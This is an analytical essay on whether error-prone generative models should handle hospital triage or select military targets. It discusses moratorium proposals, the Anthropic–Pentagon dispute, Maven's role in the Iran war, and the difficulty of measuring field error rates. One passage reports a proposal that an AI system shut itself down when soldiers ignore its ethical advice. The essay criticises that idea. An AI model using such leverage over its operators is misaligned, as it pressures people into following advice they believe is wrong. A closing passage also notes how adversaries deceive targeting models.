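Before the hospital hands its telephone line to the model, it should be able to answer these questions:

- Who would take the calls otherwise, and how often do they err on the same kinds of call? Danish nurses and general practitioners differed by a factor of two.
- Which errors kill people or do permanent damage, and how often does the model make those? Fewer misses can still mean more deaths.
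- What would happen if the model failed for every caller at once, and how soon would anyone notice?
- Whose risk would rise, and could a nurse take those calls instead?
- How many emergencies did the test include, and would the model still beat the nurse at the bottom of its likely range?
- Will the hospital learn what happened to the callers it told to stay at home? Without that, it cannot score the model as forecasters score theirs.
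- If the hospital had to switch the model off tomorrow, who could still do the work?
- Who will explain an error to the family, pay compensation and have the fault corrected?
- Is the model establishing a fact, or choosing between people's interests? If it is choosing, a low error rate does not settle whether the hospital may delegate.

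## Should fallible models select targets or control weapons?

A military strike involves a question of fact and a choice between people's interests. Somebody has to establish what a building is, then decide whether destroying it is worth the danger to people nearby. A generative model could recommend targets to a person who makes that decision, or it could select a target and control the weapon on its own. In 2026 American officials and AI companies argued mainly about weapons that attack without a human decision, but militaries already use AI to help people choose targets.

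### The case for a moratorium

Cummings would prohibit both uses. She wants governments and other organisations to bar generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon until researchers can reliably predict its hallucinations and developers have real-world sites for testing it. She thinks it isn't ready even as an assistive tool.

Her argument starts from four levels of reasoning. A drone needs skills, such as staying level, and rules, such as keeping within a given area. When no rule fits, it needs enough knowledge to form a new plan, and when information is missing or deceptive, it needs something like an expert's judgment. She thinks existing automation handles skills and rules well, but not knowledge or judgment. In 2023 a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The US Air Force lost the drone because it had no rule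 for protecting itself and time delays kept its remote operators from intervening.

Some companies hope that a language model can supply the missing judgment. Cummings replies that it would add uncertainty, because nobody knows when it will hallucinate. Human supervision would not solve this, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and begin to follow the machine's recommendations without question. Experiments on automation bias support her, since wrong advice misled even physicians who had more than ten minutes per case. A weapon on its way to a target also usually can't stop and wait for help, as a driverless car in difficulty often can.

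She also presents the opposing view that restrictions slow innovation and that learned systems mature only through real use. Until self-driving cars were on the road, nobody knew how often they would brake for objects that weren't there. She accepts that simulation alone would probably never make generative AI fit for weapons. She proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and a new science of testing that includes physical test ranges. Her proposal answers the objection about innovation, but it doesn't address the stronger objection that people also choose wrong targets and a model might choose fewer.

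Several of her figures are out of date. She cites tests in which GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12 per cent of attempts and got between 43 and 68 per cent of difficult eye diagnoses right, far fewer than trainee doctors did. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has since scored more than twice as high as generalist physicians on very hard cases, and AI systems have proved research-level theorems, although she describes mathematics as a weakness. The hallucination rates she quotes, 33 to 79 per cent for OpenAI's models of 2025, are less dated. In February 2026 four leading models still got more than a quarter of the SimpleQA questions wrong, although abstaining when two attempts disagreed prevented many of these errors.

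That safeguard predicts many hallucinations but misses others, and her proposal leaves out how good the predictions would have to be before the moratorium could end.

Her comparison with self-driving cars has weakened too. She argues that because these cars need human "babysitters", weapons surely do as well. But Waymo's driverless cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even if remote staff sometimes help, a fallible learned system is evidently doing a dangerous job better than most drivers. War is harder, though, because Waymo's cars keep to streets the company has mapped, and other drivers aren't trying to deceive them.

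### Training soldiers to expect errors

Stadelmann and colleagues also believe errors are unavoidable and write that "being error-free is not part of the methodology" of AI. But they accept military use if the people involved understand why the errors happen and keep real control of the decisions.

The main example is a system that ranks possible targets using patterns from earlier conflicts. It gives one site a high priority, with high confidence, because the site closely resembles places enemy forces used in the past. But since engineers collected the training data, civilians have begun moving supplies in the same way. The system has recognised the pattern correctly, yet acting on its ranking could kill civilians. An operator who knows what has changed locally can reassess the site. A system that flags only sharp departures from normal activity may also miss a slow change that would worry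 an experienced analyst.

To prepare people for such cases, they propose "co-learning labs", where a team practises with its own AI system. They imagine a sergeant on a rescue mission who must decide within moments whether an injured stranger is the missing soldier or bait for an ambush. Exercises teach her when the system's suggestions are reliable and which signs it tends to miss. Meanwhile, cameras, radios and tracking devices record the team, and engineers use the recordings to adapt the system to her habits.

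The exercises would have the clear benefit of letting the organisers, who know who the stranger is, count the errors that the sergeant, the system and the two together make. Whether the training would improve decisions in combat is unknown. Stadelmann and colleagues acknowledge that it might instead make soldiers overconfident, and that engineers have not yet worked out how to make such systems keep learning without forgetting. More speculatively, they suggest that a team might follow the system's ethical advice more often if the system could shut itself down after the team ignored it too many times. This would do harm, because a soldier who fears losing the system would have a reason to follow advice she believes is wrong.

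Their practical recommendations are better. For each high-stakes output, somebody should write one sentence giving a human reason for acting on it, check whether conditions have changed, and actively test the output, for example with a second review. The organisation should record who may pause or override the system and how people used its output. Because AI produces more than people can check, reviewers should concentrate on anomalies, cases at the edge of what the system can handle, and irreversible decisions. A lethal strike is always irreversible, so by this standard reviewers would have to check every target properly, and an army could strike no faster than they could work. Their position therefore comes close to a ban where there is no time to review.

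### The case for use

The case for military AI rests largely on speed and the limits of human attention. Meerveld and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Stadelmann and colleagues, hope that AI could assist every step of military decision-making by reducing human bias and extracting knowledge from more data than people can absorb, but they also warn against giving it too much autonomy. Cummings quotes and disagrees with Elbaum and Panter, who go further and would let AI work "without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts".

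Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic to consider a Chinese hypersonic missile and then a swarm of drones, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic offered an exception for each, but he objected that he could not predict everything the military might need AI for over the next 20 years. A person may have too little time to respond to either attack, so refusing to automate the defence could also lead to deaths. But shooting down a missile may not require a generative model. Radar and a conventional program can recognise an object by its speed and path, much as emergency braking works without identifying what is in front of the car.

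Human error strengthens the case for using models on ordinary targets. Even experts become overconfident and inconsistent under stress, and a model that chose fewer wrong targets could save civilians. But the number of strikes matters as well as the error rate. Suppose analysts choose 50 targets a day and get 6 per cent wrong, which leads to three wrong strikes a day. With a model's help, they choose 1,000 a day and get only 2 per cent wrong, which leads to 20. If the army would strike 1,000 targets in total either way, the model reduces the number of wrong strikes from 60 to 20. If faster targeting leads the army to strike more targets, more civilians may die even though the error rate has fallen by two-thirds.

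### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the military's prompts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

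Its chief executive defended the restriction on weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that current models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and did not rule out fully autonomous ones permanently, saying they might prove critical to national defence. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability. The statement gives no error rate for Claude or for soldiers, so readers cannot tell how far the models fall short or what rate would be good enough.

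Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the military did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). But the Pentagon rejected a supplier's right to set the limits. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

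Both sides had a point. An elected government has a strong claim to decide how its armed forces fight, and no officer would want to consult a supplier during an attack. But having the authority to use a model does not make it more accurate. A developer's warning about its own product is a good reason to test it, whoever makes the final decision.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite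 result, two to one, on a parallel designation under a different law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still open in November.

The appeals court's majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Amodei had used the same word for a model that might attack the wrong target, while the judges were concerned that a model might not be available when needed. Either failure can kill people, and a commander would want to know how often each occurs. The lawsuits could not establish those rates, because they concern the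 government's powers over its suppliers.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the American military has confirmed that it used AI in the war and says that people made the final decisions. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets one after another in that time would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams splitting the targets would have had about 29 minutes for each, so the value of the human decision depended heavily on how many people were checking.

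One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. AI's role is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web (June 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

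If old intelligence was the cause, a more accurate model might have made the same mistake. A model or a human analyst given a record that describes a school as a military building can reason perfectly and still recommend striking it. The remedy would be to check the record's age and look at recent images, but a fast campaign may not allow time for that.

Anthropic's restriction would not have prevented such a strike, because it applies to weapons that act without a person. A moratorium like the one Cummings proposes would have kept any generative model out of the targeting process. (She disclosed that she had advised Palantir's privacy and civil liberties committee.) The effect of Stadelmann and colleagues' standard would depend on whether reviewers had the time and independent information to reject a target.

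### Human judgment without an error rate

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The latest version known in mid-2026, issued in 2023, aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but it does not set a maximum error rate. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each target.

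Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* more cautiously says the memo implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The directive seems to have survived the memo, since President Trump ordered it rewritten on 5 June.

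That order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. One aim of the order was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use more autonomous systems. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had set deadlines for organising a new command that Hegseth proposed in October.

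The rules also have to define what they cover. CSIS argues that the software behind the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring systems like Maven under the rules for weapons, even if a pilot releases the bomb.

International rules are less developed. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and in 2019 they endorsed non-binding principles that keep people responsible for decisions to use weapons. But international forums still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, but neither those laws nor the 2019 principles set an acceptable error rate. So a commander cannot determine from "any lawful use" how accurate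 a model must be.

### Why nobody knows the error rate in the field

A limit on errors would be hard to enforce, because disputes over whether a target was the right one often go unresolved. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory. The United States said the sign was a trick and that the plant made biological weapons. Cummings notes that people still dispute whether the plant was a legitimate target. If a model had recommended the strike, nobody could say with confidence whether it had made an error.

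Even when the truth could be found, investigators may not reach the site. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes, and investigators establish the facts about 200 of them, finding 10 errors. The other 800 could all be correct or all be wrong, so the true error rate is between 1 and 81 per cent. If the 200 were a random sample, the estimate would be 5 per cent, with a likely range of about 3 to 9 per cent. In practice, investigators tend to look at strikes that led to complaints or news reports, and they often can't enter enemy territory. An army that wanted to know its error rate could choose strikes at random and investigate those as thoroughly as possible.

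That would still leave out the targets the model wrongly rejected, since nobody investigates a strike that did not happen. The army's own records can also be misleading. If the army counts everyone it kills as a combatant unless somebody proves otherwise, its error rate will look close to zero, and a model trained on those records will learn to repeat the mistakes.

Tests before deployment avoid these problems because the testers know the right answers. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real uses and compare its responses with people's, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If a system made no errors on 300 realistic test targets, testers could be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that its error rate is below 1 per cent.

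But the result applies only if the real targets resemble those in the test, and an enemy, unlike a patient being triaged, has a strong reason to make them different. Stadelmann and colleagues warn that opponents can plant false material in public sources or imitate the patterns a system looks for. Once an army learns how the other side's model tells military vehicles from civilian ones, it can hide its own among civilian vehicles.
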